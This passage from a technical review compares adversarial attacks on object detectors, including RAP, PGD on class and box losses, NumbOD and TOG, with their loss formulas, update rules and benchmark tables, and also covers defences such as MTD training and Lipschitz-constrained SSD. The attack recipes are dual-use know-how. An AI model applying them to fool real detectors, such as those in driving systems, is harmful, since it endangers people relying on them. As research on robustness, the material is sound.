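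Mohamad Nezami and colleagues conclude that the most confident object is harder to attack than the most frequent one because it needs more noise relative to the size of the mask. Their measure is biased toward this result because it divides the L2 length of the change by the mask's area. For noise of constant strength, L2 grows only with the square root of the area, so a small mask gets a higher score even if each pixel changes by the same amount. The total change was slightly smaller for the most confident object, and attacking it took fewer iterations.

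They also fed the attacked images to a system that writes captions from the detector's boxes. The DAG baseline produced captions unrelated to the picture. For example, the caption for a man riding a horse in front of a crowd became "A bunch of food on a grill with meat being dogs". Pick-Object-Attack changed the captions much less, and in one case turned a caption about a sheep lying in the grass into one about a cat. On BLEU-1, a measure of how many words two captions share, its untargeted attack on the most confident object scored 70 against the original captions, while the DAG baseline scored 23. Both perturbations are hard to see in the image, but someone reading the captions would notice DAG's much sooner.

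## Attacks on box position and size

DAG and Pick-Object-Attack change the class scores of a detector's boxes. An attacker can instead target the four offsets that set each box's position and size. These offsets are continuous regression outputs, so they have no built-in threshold between right and wrong, unlike a predicted class, which changes when another class's logit becomes the highest.

DeepFool in its usual form needs a decision boundary whose distance it can estimate, and box position and size do not have one. PGD needs only a loss with a gradient, so researchers have attacked boxes with gradient steps. They still have to choose whether the loss rewards distance from the true box, closeness to a wrong box that the attacker has picked, or movement in one direction. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021), a paper on adversarial patches (small areas of an image that the attacker may repaint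 freely), uses movement in one direction. Its loss adds up the horizontal offsets of all boxes on the target object, weighting each box by its IoU with the object's own box. This sum has no threshold at which the attack counts as successful.

Success depends instead on the IoU threshold that the evaluator applies afterwards. Suppose that a predicted box fits its object exactly. If it slides sideways by a fraction s of its width, its IoU becomes (1 − s) / (1 + s), which drops below 0.5 only when s exceeds one third. Other changes have their own limits:

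| Change to an exact box | Needed for IoU below 0.5 | Needed for IoU below 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift | over 33% of the width | over 14% |
| Equal shift sideways and downwards | over 18% of each side | over 7% |
| Both sides longer, same centre | over 41% | over 15% |
| Both sides shorter, same centre | over 29% | over 13% |

A loss on the offsets grows with every bit of movement, including all the movement that leaves the box correct.

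### Robust Adversarial Perturbation

Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, attacked the region proposal network. Without good proposals, the detector's second stage has nothing useful to classify. They present the method, usually called RAP, as a black-box attack because the attacker needs no knowledge of the second stage. However, the attacker still needs the weights and gradients of a region proposal network, and the attack works best on the detector that network came from.

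The target set consists of the positive proposals, which RAP defines as those with an IoU above 0.1 with some true object and an objectness above 0.4. Let zⱼ be 1 for a positive proposal and 0 for any other, and let sⱼ be its objectness. The label loss is

L(label) = Σⱼ zⱼ log sⱼ

and the shape loss is

L(shape) = Σⱼ zⱼ [ (Δxⱼ − τ)² + (Δyⱼ − τ)² + (Δwⱼ − τ)² + (Δhⱼ − τ)² ]

where Δx, Δy, Δw and Δh are the four predicted offsets. The attacker changes the image to reduce the sum of the two losses. Reducing the label loss lowers the objectness of positive proposals, and reducing the shape loss pulls their offsets towards τ.

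Li and colleagues set τ to 100,000. On an anchor 128 pixels wide, an offset that large would shift the box by 12.8 million pixels. No perturbation will come close to that, so in practice τ only sets a direction. The attack tries to increase all four offsets, which would move boxes right and down and make them wider and taller.

The size of τ also affects the balance between the two losses. The derivative of one squared term is 2(Δx − τ), or about −200,000, while the derivative of log s with respect to the objectness logit is 1 − s, which never exceeds 1. Unless the pixels influence the logit far more strongly than they influence the offsets, the shape loss determines almost the whole direction of each step. *Threatening Patch Attacks on Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images* (2023) criticizes RAP for this, warning that the box gradient can outweigh the classification gradient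 and stall the attack. It adds that the loss keeps pulling on the boxes for the whole run, and proposes a loss based on IoU instead. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors* (2018) also drops τ. Its loss pushes the offsets away from their true values, on the expectation that this will be more effective.

Each RAP step moves the image I against the gradient g of the combined loss, after scaling g to a fixed L2 length:

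Iₜ₊₁ = clip( Iₜ − 30 · g / ‖g‖₂ )

The clipping keeps pixel values between 0 and 255. A run stops after 210 steps, or earlier if no positive proposals remain or the image becomes too distorted. RAP measures distortion by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls as the change grows:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀( 255² / mean squared change )

Li and colleagues require at least 30 decibels in the brightness channel, because lossy image compression typically gives between 30 and 50. This allows a root-mean-square change of about 8 brightness levels, which is a loose limit for such short steps. On a 1000 × 600 image, 210 steps in the same direction would produce a root-mean-square change of only 4.7 levels in the colour values. In the experiments, every run used all 210 steps and stayed above 30 decibels. If this is literally true, no run eliminated all positive proposals, because the algorithm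 stops early when none remain.

The tests used 3,000 random images from COCO's 2014 validation set. Li and colleagues computed perturbations on the region proposal networks of five Faster R-CNN detectors with different backbones, a backbone being the convolutional network that produces the feature map. The table gives each detector's mAP in per cent at two IoU thresholds when the perturbation came from its own region proposal network:

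| Backbone | Original, IoU 0.5 | After RAP | Original, IoU 0.7 | After RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 59.2 | 5.1 | 47.3 | 3.1 |
| MobileNet | 47.1 | 11.0 | 32.6 | 6.1 |
| ResNet50 | 59.5 | 10.5 | 49.4 | 6.6 |
| ResNet101 | 63.5 | 16.8 | 53.6 | 11.0 |
| ResNet152 | 64.8 | 17.3 | 54.5 | 10.6 |

Random Gaussian noise lowered the scores of these detectors by less than one point. The perturbations did much less damage to detectors with backbones other than the one they were computed on. For instance, the perturbation computed on VGG16 lowered the ResNet50 detector only from 59.5% to 47.9% at an IoU of 0.5. The most effective attack on R-FCN, a sixth detector whose region proposal network was not attacked, added all five perturbations together at half strength and reduced its mAP from 60.1% to 47.0%.

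The shape loss was RAP's main novelty, but Li and colleagues report no results without it, so we can't tell from their figures how much it contributed. Its effect is also hard to predict from the design. Faster R-CNN's second stage adjusts every box again and may correct some of the displacement. But the second stage uses the same feature map as the region proposal network, so the perturbation may also disrupt it directly.

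### PGD on one training loss at a time

A simpler way to attack boxes is to run PGD on the detector's own box loss. SSD suits this well because its training loss has just two terms, which *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) writes as

L(box) = Σ smooth-L1( predicted box − true box ), over positive boxes

L(class) = − Σ log p(true class), over positive boxes, − Σ log p, over negative boxes

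Smooth L1 is a squared error for small differences and a linear error for large ones. PGD can increase either term without optimizing the other.

The class loss includes boxes on empty background, so an attack that raises it pushes the detector towards finding objects in road and sky as well as failing to recognise real ones. The box loss covers only boxes matched to a real object. Raising it moves each box further in the direction of its existing error, so a box slightly too far to the left moves further left, while RAP would pull it to the right. The derivative of the box loss is close to zero for an almost perfect box, but this doesn't weaken PGD much because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry.

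In *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, Zhang and Wang (2019) ran both attacks on an SSD with a VGG16 backbone and 300 × 300 pixel inputs. They allowed an L∞ change of up to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255 and measured mAP at an IoU of 0.5 on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set. The detector scored 72.1% on the original images, 1.5% after the attack on the class loss and 0.0% after the attack on the box loss. Even a limit of 2 reduced its mAP to about 4%.

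An attack that uses only the box loss may also damage the class scores, so an mAP of zero does not prove that it moved every box off its object. Zhang and Wang therefore measured the effects on classes and boxes separately. For default boxes with an IoU above 0.5 with a true object, they used the network's outputs before NMS to measure class accuracy and the mean IoU between predicted and true boxes. Each attack lowered both measures after a single PGD step with a budget of 8. They explain that an attack on one output can break the whole detector because both outputs depend on the same backbone and because NMS uses class scores and box positions together to select which boxes to keep.

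More recent results support the explanation based on the backbone. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, ran 40 steps of PGD on the sum of the class and box losses with an L∞ budget of 16/255. On 1,000 driving images from the BDD100k dataset, this reduced the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet50 backbone from 30.2% to 0.18%. The same attacked images reduced the mAP of RetinaNet, a one-stage detector with the same type of backbone, from 28.7% to 2.2%. A Faster R-CNN with a Swin transformer backbone fell only from 31.8% to 17.0%, so sharing a backbone type mattered more than sharing a detector design.

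*Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2022) argues instead that an attack on the class loss or the box loss alone is unlikely to damage both outputs. It proposes attacking the objectness loss, which it places between the two. Zhang and Wang's measurements show that on SSD, attacking either the class loss or the box loss damages both outputs. But SSD has no separate objectness output, so these measurements don't settle the question for YOLO.

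### How the two gradients relate

Zhang and Wang also compared the gradients of the class loss and the box loss directly. For one image, they computed both gradients with respect to every pixel value and plotted the pairs against each other. The points did not lie along a diagonal line, as they would have if the two gradients matched. The gradients partly agreed in direction but differed in size, and for many pixels the change that most increased one loss was not a good change for increasing the other.

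To see where the attacks end up, they started many runs from random points within the budget around one image, some on the class loss and some on the box loss. They then mapped the finished images with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions. The two groups partly overlapped, but each also had a region of its own. This is only a visual check on a single image, and t-SNE doesn't preserve distances reliably, but the result agrees with the comparison of gradients.

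This matters for any attack that adds the two losses. If a pixel's class gradient is +0.3 and its box gradient is −0.2, the sum is +0.1, and a signed step increases the class loss but lowers the box loss. If the box gradient is −2.0 instead, the sum is −1.7 and the step does the opposite. In the worst case, one loss may grow without limit and dominate the total (*Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, 2021).

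### Adversarial training with two losses

Zhang and Wang used this observation in a defence. Adversarial training means attacking the network while it learns and updating its weights on the attacked images. Applied directly to a detector, this would mean attacking the total loss. Their method, which they call MTD, attacks each loss separately and then chooses between the results:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the training image.
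2. Take one signed step of size ε on the class loss and clip the result to the budget.
3. From the same starting point, do the same with the box loss.
4. Compute the total loss on both attacked images and keep the image where it is higher.
5. Update the weights to reduce the total loss on that image.

Each attacked image uses only one of the two gradients, so they can't cancel each other out. The table compares MTD with training on class attacks only, on box attacks only, and on the total loss. All figures are mAP in per cent at an IoU of 0.5, with an attack budget of 8.

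| Training | Original images | RAP | DAG | Box-loss PGD | Class-loss PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 6.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Class attacks | 46.7 | 43.4 | 28.0 | 32.2 | 21.8 |
| Box attacks | 51.9 | 43.6 | 17.2 | 26.5 | 23.7 |
| Total loss | 38.7 | 40.8 | 26.4 | 27.2 | 18.3 |
| MTD | 48.0 | 44.9 | 28.5 | 31.9 | 29.1 |

MTD did best against every attack except box-loss PGD, where training on class attacks scored 0.3 points higher. Training on the total loss did worst on the original images and against class-loss PGD. Zhang and Wang attribute this to the conflict between the gradients.

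Unexpectedly, training against attacks on one loss gave better protection against attacks on the other. Under box-loss PGD, the detector trained on class attacks scored 32.2%, compared with 26.5% for the one trained on box attacks. The detector trained on box attacks led by 23.7% to 21.8% under class-loss PGD, although its higher score on the original images may explain that small gap. This pattern again suggests that the features shared by both outputs are important.

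The table also shows that attacking the class loss does more damage than attacking the box loss on all four hardened detectors. On the standard detector, the attack on the box loss is slightly stronger, but the detector scores so close to zero under both attacks that the difference means little.

### LipSSD

A 2026 comparison covers more attacks and datasets. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, published in July, built versions of SSD that resist attacks by construction. A function g is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input:

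‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂

When L is small, a small change to the image can change the output only slightly. Lébé and colleagues replaced SSD's convolutional layers with layers for which L is 1 and constrained the class output in the same way. They left the final box-prediction layers unconstrained because it is unclear how well Lipschitz networks handle regression. They also trained a looser variant, SLipSSD, that gives up some robustness for accuracy.

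They tested all three detectors on PASCAL VOC with an L2 budget of 3.0 for images with values from 0 to 1. On a 300 × 300 colour image, this corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 1.5 brightness levels. An L∞ perturbation that used the full budget of 8 everywhere, as Zhang and Wang's setting allows, would have an L2 length of about 16. The attacks were 40 steps of PGD on each loss, 100 steps of DAG, and 50 steps each of three attacks from TOG, Chow and colleagues' framework for creating false detections, removing true ones or changing their classes. The figures are mAP in per cent at an IoU of 0.5:

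| Attack | SSD | SLipSSD | LipSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 65.1 | 56.6 |
| PGD on the class loss | 1.8 | 7.4 | 16.6 |
| PGD on the box loss | 2.6 | 16.4 | 33.2 |
| DAG | 0.0 | 7.0 | 25.7 |
| TOG, fabrication | 1.9 | 24.1 | 41.4 |
| TOG, vanishing | 2.2 | 19.5 | 37.4 |
| TOG, mislabelling | 1.2 | 40.0 | 52.0 |

Attacking the class loss is more effective on all three detectors. The gap is under one point on standard SSD, where both attacks reduce performance to almost nothing, but 16.6 points on LipSSD. Testing only standard SSD would hide most of this difference.

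LipSSD also resists the attack on the box loss much better than standard SSD, even though its final box layers are unconstrained. In an experiment on SLipSSD, Lébé and colleagues varied one setting of the classification loss and found that it also changed how well the detector withstood PGD on the box loss. They suggest that the setting alters the features the backbone learns.

The ranking depends on the dataset, however. On KITTI, a driving dataset with cars, cyclists and pedestrians, attacking the class loss was again more effective against all three detectors at a budget of 1.0. On LARD, where the task is to find airport runways in images from flight simulators, attacking the box loss was slightly more effective. It left standard SSD with 1.6%, against 2.6% for the class loss, and LipSSD with 20.3%, against 22.4%. Lébé and colleagues do not explain the reversal. A plausible reason is that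 LARD has no other object class to confuse a runway with, and most images contain only one very small runway, so a shift of a few pixels can take the IoU below 0.5. The differences on SSD are small and come from a sample of 1,000 images.

Lébé and colleagues also repeated Zhang and Wang's MTD training, using L2 attacks with a budget of 1. With the original recipe, the detector scored 46.6% on unaltered PASCAL VOC images, close to the 48.0% that Zhang and Wang reported. A version without batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations during training, scored 64.1%. It was also more robust, scoring 16.8% under PGD on the class loss and 33.3% under PGD on the box loss at a test budget of 5.0, compared with 7.5% and 24.9% for the original recipe. Much of the apparent accuracy loss from MTD therefore came from how the network was built and trained. In both versions, attacking the class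 loss still reduced accuracy more than attacking the box loss.

### NumbOD

The attacks on SSD raise one loss at a time. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *NumbOD*, a paper presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, instead argue that an attack truly deceives a detector only if both the classes and the boxes end up wrong. Their attack reduces a sum of three losses:

J = J(box) + 100 · J(class) + J(frequency)

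The box loss is the smooth L1 distance between the corners of each targeted box and the point (0, 0) at the edge of the image, averaged over the boxes. Sending the top-left and bottom-right corners to the same point both moves the box and shrinks it towards nothing. Unlike RAP's τ, this is a target inside the image that a box could in principle reach. The class loss is

J(class) = mean of log p(true class) − mean of log p

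so reducing it makes objects look like background. The frequency loss uses a wavelet transform to separate coarse shapes from fine texture, then rewards changes to the texture and penalises changes to the shapes.

NumbOD targets only a small set of predicted boxes. For the box loss, it takes the k boxes with the highest IoU for each object. For the class loss, it takes the k with the highest IoU among the predicted boxes that already have the right class. The attack runs for 50 iterations with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

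Zhou and colleagues assume that the NumbOD attacker has white-box access to the model and access to the dataset. The attacker needs gradients to reduce J and the true boxes and labels to choose the targets. Zhou and colleagues call NumbOD "model-agnostic" because its losses use only the detector's final outputs, so the same method works whether or not the detector has a region proposal network.

The attack was effective on all nine detectors tested, each with a ResNet50 backbone. On COCO, the mAP at an IoU of 0.5 fell to between 0.27% for Cascade R-CNN and 5.49% for VFNet, from clean scores of about 51% for both. The comparison with earlier attacks on Faster R-CNN gives mAP in per cent at two IoU thresholds:

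| Attack | COCO, 0.5 | COCO, 0.75 | VOC, 0.5 | VOC, 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.98 | 34.74 | 74.45 | 57.08 |
| FGSM | 17.81 | 8.75 | 33.15 | 20.08 |
| RAP | 11.30 | 4.90 | 47.46 | 30.98 |
| TOG | 8.90 | 3.90 | 5.25 | 3.23 |
| PGD | 3.96 | 1.36 | 7.46 | 1.90 |
| DAG | 3.36 | 1.42 | 5.44 | 1.82 |
| NumbOD | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.04 |

RAP was surprisingly weak on PASCAL VOC, where it did less damage than single-step FGSM despite distorting the images more. It ran with its original settings and has no L∞ budget, so this row is not a comparison at equal strength. Zhou and colleagues also describe RAP as ineffective against one-stage detectors because these detectors have no region proposal network. That is true of the published procedure, but Zhang and Wang ran a version with signed steps on SSD and reduced its mAP from 72.1% to 6.6%.

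### Whether moving boxes adds damage

RAP and NumbOD are both based on the assumption that attacking boxes as well as classes does more damage than attacking classes alone. When damage is measured by mAP, the possible gain is smaller than it seems, because moving the box of a car that the detector already classifies as background cannot lower the score further. A box attack can add damage only through objects that are still classified correctly after the class attack, and only if it moves their boxes far enough that their IoU falls below the threshold.

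Zhou and colleagues tested the contribution of each loss by removing it, using Faster R-CNN on COCO:

| Version of NumbOD | mAP at 0.5 | mAP at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Without the box loss | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Without the class loss | 8.67 | 1.29 |

The box loss accounts for 0.03 points of mAP, and the class loss for more than 8. Attacking the boxes does work by itself, since the version without the class loss still lowers the detector's mAP from 50.98% to 8.67%, but it adds almost nothing to the class attack. This result is limited because the class attack leaves less than half a point of mAP for anything else to remove. Zhou and colleagues could reply that mAP is the wrong measure, because an attack can score well on it while the boxes stay on the main objects, as they observed with an earlier attack called LGP. But their evidence that their attack displaces boxes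 better is a set of example images. A measure such as the mean IoU of the surviving boxes would have tested this directly.

RAP supports the claim no better. In Zhang and Wang's tests, its combined loss left standard SSD with 6.6%, whereas PGD on the class loss alone left 1.5%. RAP's scores fall more steeply at the stricter IoU threshold, as expected if the boxes have moved, but so do DAG's, and DAG doesn't attack boxes. RAP leaves the VGG16 detector with 8.6% of its original mAP at an IoU of 0.5 and 6.6% at 0.7. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison on COCO, DAG leaves 6.6% of the original score at 0.5 and 4.1% at 0.75.

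*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports a pilot experiment that used IoU as the only loss for a patch. The patch failed to hide the object even on a single image. It lowered the IoU only to about 0.6, and the confidence stayed high. A box with an IoU of 0.6 is correct at a threshold of 0.5 and wrong at 0.75, so whether the detection counts as an error depends on the benchmark. A patch is also weaker than a perturbation of the whole image, which may be why Zhang and Wang's attack on the box loss was so much more effective.

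The same paper gives a reason to attack both confidence and box coordinates. An attack on confidence alone suppresses the best-fitting boxes, but a worse box with moderate confidence may then survive NMS and replace them. If its IoU is still above 0.5, the detector has effectively recovered. Lowering the IoU of these replacement boxes would prevent that recovery, and this is the clearest case in which a box loss could reduce mAP further.

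Runway detection comes closest to showing such an effect. Lébé and colleagues also attacked FCOS, a one-stage detector without anchors, on LARD. PGD on the class loss reduced mAP from 96.5% to 16.0%, while PGD on the box loss reduced it to 2.2%. On the Lipschitz version of FCOS, the same attacks reduced mAP from 88.8% to 67.1% and 37.4%, respectively. Both detectors kept enough accuracy under the class-loss attack for the extra damage from the box loss to show. The study did not run PGD on the sum of the two losses, so even these results don't show how much a combined attack would gain over the stronger of the two single-loss attacks.

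## Attacks that make objects vanish, appear or change class

PGD on a detector's training loss badly damages the output, but the attacker can't choose the kind of error. A car may disappear, be labelled a bus or get lost among false boxes. *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020), short for "targeted adversarial objectness gradient", keeps PGD's update but gives the attacker this choice. The technical report covers two one-stage detectors, SSD and YOLOv3. Their later paper, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, adds Faster R-CNN.

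The same attack works on one-stage and two-stage detectors because it needs only a training loss with a gradient, which any detector trained by backpropagation has. By contrast, DAG and RAP, as published, need a region proposal network.

### The four updates

The attacker chooses which loss to use, which list of detections that loss treats as correct, and whether to go up or down. In the later paper, Chow and colleagues define four versions:

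- Untargeted: xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, O)) )
- Vanishing: xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓ L_obj(xₜ, ∅)) )
- Fabrication: xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L_obj(xₜ, ∅)) )
- Mislabelling: xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, O*)) )

L is the full training loss and L_obj is its objectness term. O is the list of objects in the image, ∅ is an empty list, and O* is O with new class labels.

The untargeted attack moves the detector's output away from the correct answer in any direction that raises the loss, so its effect varies between images. In four examples on Faster R-CNN, it produced false objects in three images and left the fourth, a picture of two cats, with no detections.

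The vanishing attack lowers the detector's loss against an empty list of objects, which moves its output towards what it should report for an empty scene. The fabrication attack raises the same loss, moving the output away from an empty scene.

To make a detector mislabel an object, the attacker edits the list of correct detections. For a street photograph of a person, a car and a stop sign, the attacker might relabel the stop sign as an umbrella and leave everything else unchanged. Gradient descent on the full loss then moves the sign's predicted class towards "umbrella", while the objectness and box terms, which DAG's loss lacks, keep all three boxes in place.

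The technical report defines vanishing and fabrication with the full loss. This makes no difference for vanishing on YOLOv3, because the box and class terms apply only to candidates assigned to an object. When the target list is empty, those terms are zero and only the objectness term remains. The report's fabrication attack, however, increases the full loss with the detector's original detections as the correct answer, which is nearly the same as the later paper's untargeted attack. It also lowers the scores of real objects, whereas the later paper's fabrication attack raises every candidate's objectness.

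### One candidate by hand

With an empty scene as the target, every candidate should have an objectness of 0, and the objectness loss becomes

L_obj = − Σᵢ log(1 − qᵢ)

where qᵢ is the objectness of candidate i. The network computes qᵢ from an objectness logit zᵢ as qᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−zᵢ)).

A candidate on the car with a logit of 2 has an objectness of 0.88. It adds −log(0.12), or 2.13, to the loss. The derivative of −log(1 − q) with respect to q is 1 / (1 − q), and the derivative of q with respect to z is q(1 − q). Their product is q, so the gradient at the logit is 0.88. It is positive, which means that a higher logit gives a higher loss. The two attacks therefore move the same candidate in opposite directions:

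| Logit | Objectness | Empty-scene loss | Reached by |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.13 | descent (vanishing) |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | descent (vanishing) |
| 2 | 0.88 | 2.13 | starting point |
| 4 | 0.98 | 4.02 | ascent (fabrication) |

A candidate on an empty patch of road might have an objectness of 0.05, or a logit of −2.94. Its loss and gradient are both 0.05, and the gradient is about one eighteenth of the car's. Fabrication depends on strengthening candidates like this one, so such a small gradient looks like a problem.

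The sign step removes much of the problem. By the chain rule, the gradient for a single pixel value x is

∂L_obj / ∂x = Σᵢ qᵢ · ∂zᵢ / ∂x

so each candidate's objectness acts as its weight in the sum. If a pixel affects only the road candidate, the weight of 0.05 shrinks the gradient without changing its sign, and the pixel still moves by the full step α. Suppose that the absolute derivatives of the road candidate's logit add up to 100 over all pixel values. A step of 0.008 then raises the logit by 0.8 in the linear approximation, which takes the objectness from 0.05 to 0.10. The rise would be the same if the weight were 0.88. With a budget of 0.031 the logit can rise by at most 3.1, just enough to bring the objectness to 0.54.

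The weights matter for pixels that affect several candidates, because TOG adds up the gradients before it takes the sign. If raising a pixel strengthens the car candidate and weakens each road candidate equally strongly, it takes 18 road candidates to outweigh the car and flip the sign. A detector has thousands of candidates, so many weak ones can outweigh a strong one. Ten thousand candidates with an objectness of 0.05 would add about 513 to the loss, compared with 2.13 for the car. In practice, a trained detector gives most of the background a much lower objectness than 0.05, so the background's total weight is smaller.

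The weights also change during the attack. In a vanishing attack, a candidate loses weight as its objectness falls, so the next steps concentrate on candidates whose objectness is still high. In a fabrication attack, a false candidate gains weight as its objectness rises, up to a maximum of 1. But the car starts with a weight of 0.88, so a fabrication attack also strengthens the correct detection of the car.

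Fabrication can still ruin the detector's mAP, because false boxes that rank above the true ones lower precision at every recall level. False boxes that all rank below the true ones don't lower mAP.

NMS limits how many false boxes an attacker can create, because it keeps only one of the strengthened candidates that share a class and overlap heavily. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) describes two attacks aimed at this step. Daedalus shrinks the boxes until they no longer overlap, so NMS deletes none of them and the detector outputs very dense false positives. PhantomSponges adds so many false objects that NMS becomes slow, and it can preserve the real detections. TOG's fabrication loss has no term for box size and relies on false candidates appearing in different places.

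### Detectors without an objectness output

The vanishing and fabrication updates assume an objectness term, which SSD does not have. Li and Shafto (2024), in *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks*, set out which losses they used to run TOG on five detectors:

| Detector | Vanishing | Mislabelling |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | objectness | class |
| SSD | class | class |
| RetinaNet | class | class |
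| Faster R-CNN | objectness of proposals, class in second stage | class in second stage |
| Cascade R-CNN | objectness of first proposals, class in all later stages | class in all later stages |

On SSD and RetinaNet, "background" is one of the classes, so vanishing and mislabelling attacks use the same loss and differ only in the target class. Cascade R-CNN refines its boxes in several stages, which adds class losses to attack. Li and Shafto's untargeted attack uses all of the detector's training losses. Their mislabelling attack uses only the class loss, whereas Chow and colleagues' version also has terms that hold the boxes in place.

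To make a single bottle disappear, they removed only that bottle from the list of correct detections. They took the list from the detector's own predictions, since an attacker usually doesn't have the true labels. To hide which object was the target, the attack changed only pixels inside the box of another object that did not overlap it, such as a sandwich on the same table.

The attacks succeeded at least sometimes on all five detectors and for all three goals. Success was more common when the detector had low confidence in the target and when the altered object was large and close to the target. The perturbations could be large, because the main experiment let pixels take any value between black and white. Only a repeat of the experiment applied an L∞ limit of 0.05. The attacks' success shows that a detector's output for one object depends on pixels outside its box, which helps to explain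 how TOG can control a whole scene with much smaller changes.

### Results on six detectors

Chow and colleagues used an L∞ budget of 0.031, a step size of 0.008 and ten iterations, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. On the 0 to 255 scale, the budget is about 8 and the step about 2. A pixel that keeps moving in the same direction reaches the limit after four steps and then changes only if its gradient changes sign. Each run starts from the original image instead of a random point within the budget.

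The later paper reports results on all 4,952 PASCAL VOC test images and on 5,000 COCO images. YOLOv3-D has a large backbone called Darknet53, and YOLOv3-M has the small MobileNetV1. SSD300 and SSD512 differ in their input size. For mislabelling, the new class was either the most likely wrong class for each object or the least likely one. All figures are mAP in per cent:

| Detector | Original | Untargeted | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling, most likely | Mislabelling, least likely |
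|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-D, VOC | 83.43 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 3.15 | 2.80 |
| YOLOv3-M, VOC | 71.84 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 2.67 | 1.60 |
| SSD300, VOC | 76.11 | 0.86 | 5.54 | 0.57 | 2.53 | 1.44 |
| SSD512, VOC | 79.83 | 0.74 | 6.23 | 0.50 | 2.53 | 1.20 |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 67.37 | 2.64 | 0.14 | 1.24 | 2.14 | 1.44 |
| YOLOv3-D, COCO | 54.16 | 3.52 | 0.41 | 1.46 | 5.43 | 0.76 |

The COCO score of 54.16 probably uses a single IoU threshold of 0.5, because Li and Shafto's YOLOv3 scores only 33.7 on COCO's ten-threshold average.

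A low mAP does not prove that the detector failed in the way the attacker wanted, so Chow and colleagues also counted detections on YOLOv3-D, SSD512 and Faster R-CNN at different confidence thresholds. Vanishing attacks greatly reduced the number of detections at every threshold, fabrication attacks greatly increased it, and mislabelling attacks left it almost unchanged. Since all the attacks used the same budget and update rule, this is good evidence that the choice of loss determines how the detector fails.

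For mislabelling, they also measured how many of the original detections kept their box but took the chosen class. Most did when the chosen class was the most likely wrong one, but fewer than 80% did when it was the least likely, although nearly all objects received some wrong label. Yet targeting the least likely class resulted in a lower mAP on all six detectors. A small change to the features may be enough to turn a dog into a cat while leaving "dog" with a fairly high score, which can still count towards average precision. Turning the dog into an aeroplane requires a larger change, which probably lowers the "dog" score further even if "aeroplane" does not get the highest score.

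An attack took 0.36 to 1.68 seconds per image on a consumer graphics card, including detection. Faster R-CNN took the longest to attack because it was the slowest detector. Aiming for a specific effect, such as making objects vanish, added no significant time or distortion compared with the untargeted attack.

### Which goals are harder on which detector

The vanishing attack left SSD with 5.54% and 6.23%, and every other detector with less than 0.5%. This is probably because SSD gives high scores to several boxes on the same car, whereas YOLOv3 assigns each object to one candidate, so an attacker has to suppress more boxes on SSD. YOLOv3 also multiplies each candidate's class scores by its objectness score, so lowering the objectness lowers them all. On SSD, the attacker has to make the background class outscore the object classes in every box.

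The weakness may partly reflect the short runs. In Lébé and colleagues' 50-step tests on SSD, vanishing was only 0.3 points weaker than fabrication.

Faster R-CNN shows the opposite pattern, with the lowest score of all the VOC detectors under vanishing and the highest under fabrication. This fits its two-stage design, in which an object disappears if either stage rejects it, but a false object appears only if the region proposal network proposes it and the second stage assigns it a class. The difference is only about one point of mAP, so this explanation is tentative.

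Mislabelling was the hardest goal on YOLOv3. The attacker has to change the class while keeping the box and objectness intact, and Zhang and Wang's comparison of gradients showed that changing a pixel to help with one part of the loss can hurt another. Vanishing and fabrication avoid this conflict because each uses a single loss term. The untargeted attack does not avoid it, which may be why it was less effective than vanishing on Faster R-CNN, even though it uses more of the loss and accepts any kind of error.

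The results also depend on the implementation. The fabrication attack left SSD512 with 8.34% in the technical report and 0.50% in the later paper. The new loss cannot be the only reason, because the later untargeted attack uses almost the same update as the old fabrication attack, yet left SSD512 with 0.74%. The vanishing attack also became stronger, leaving 6.23% instead of 9.90%.

### Comparison with DAG, RAP and UEA

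On Faster R-CNN, Chow and colleagues compared untargeted TOG with DAG, RAP and UEA, the attack that Wei and colleagues developed. UEA trains a separate network to generate perturbations that disrupt the detector's feature map. The table gives L2 per pixel, multiplied by 1,000. SSIM measures the similarity of two images and is 1 if they are identical:

| Attack | mAP (%) | Seconds per image | L∞ | L2 | SSIM |
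|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG | 2.64 | 1.68 | 0.031 | 0.058 | 0.862 |
| DAG | 3.56 | 7.99 | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.999 |
| RAP | 4.78 | 4.04 | 0.082 | 0.010 | 0.994 |
| UEA | 18.07 | 0.17 | 0.343 | 0.191 | 0.652 |

Chow and colleagues call TOG the most powerful of the four attacks, but it beats DAG by less than one point. TOG's sign step moves almost every pixel, and its L2 change was nearly 30 times as large as DAG's. The ranking might well be different if the L2 changes were the same size. TOG has clearer advantages in that it is faster, works on a wider range of detectors and lets the attacker choose the goal.

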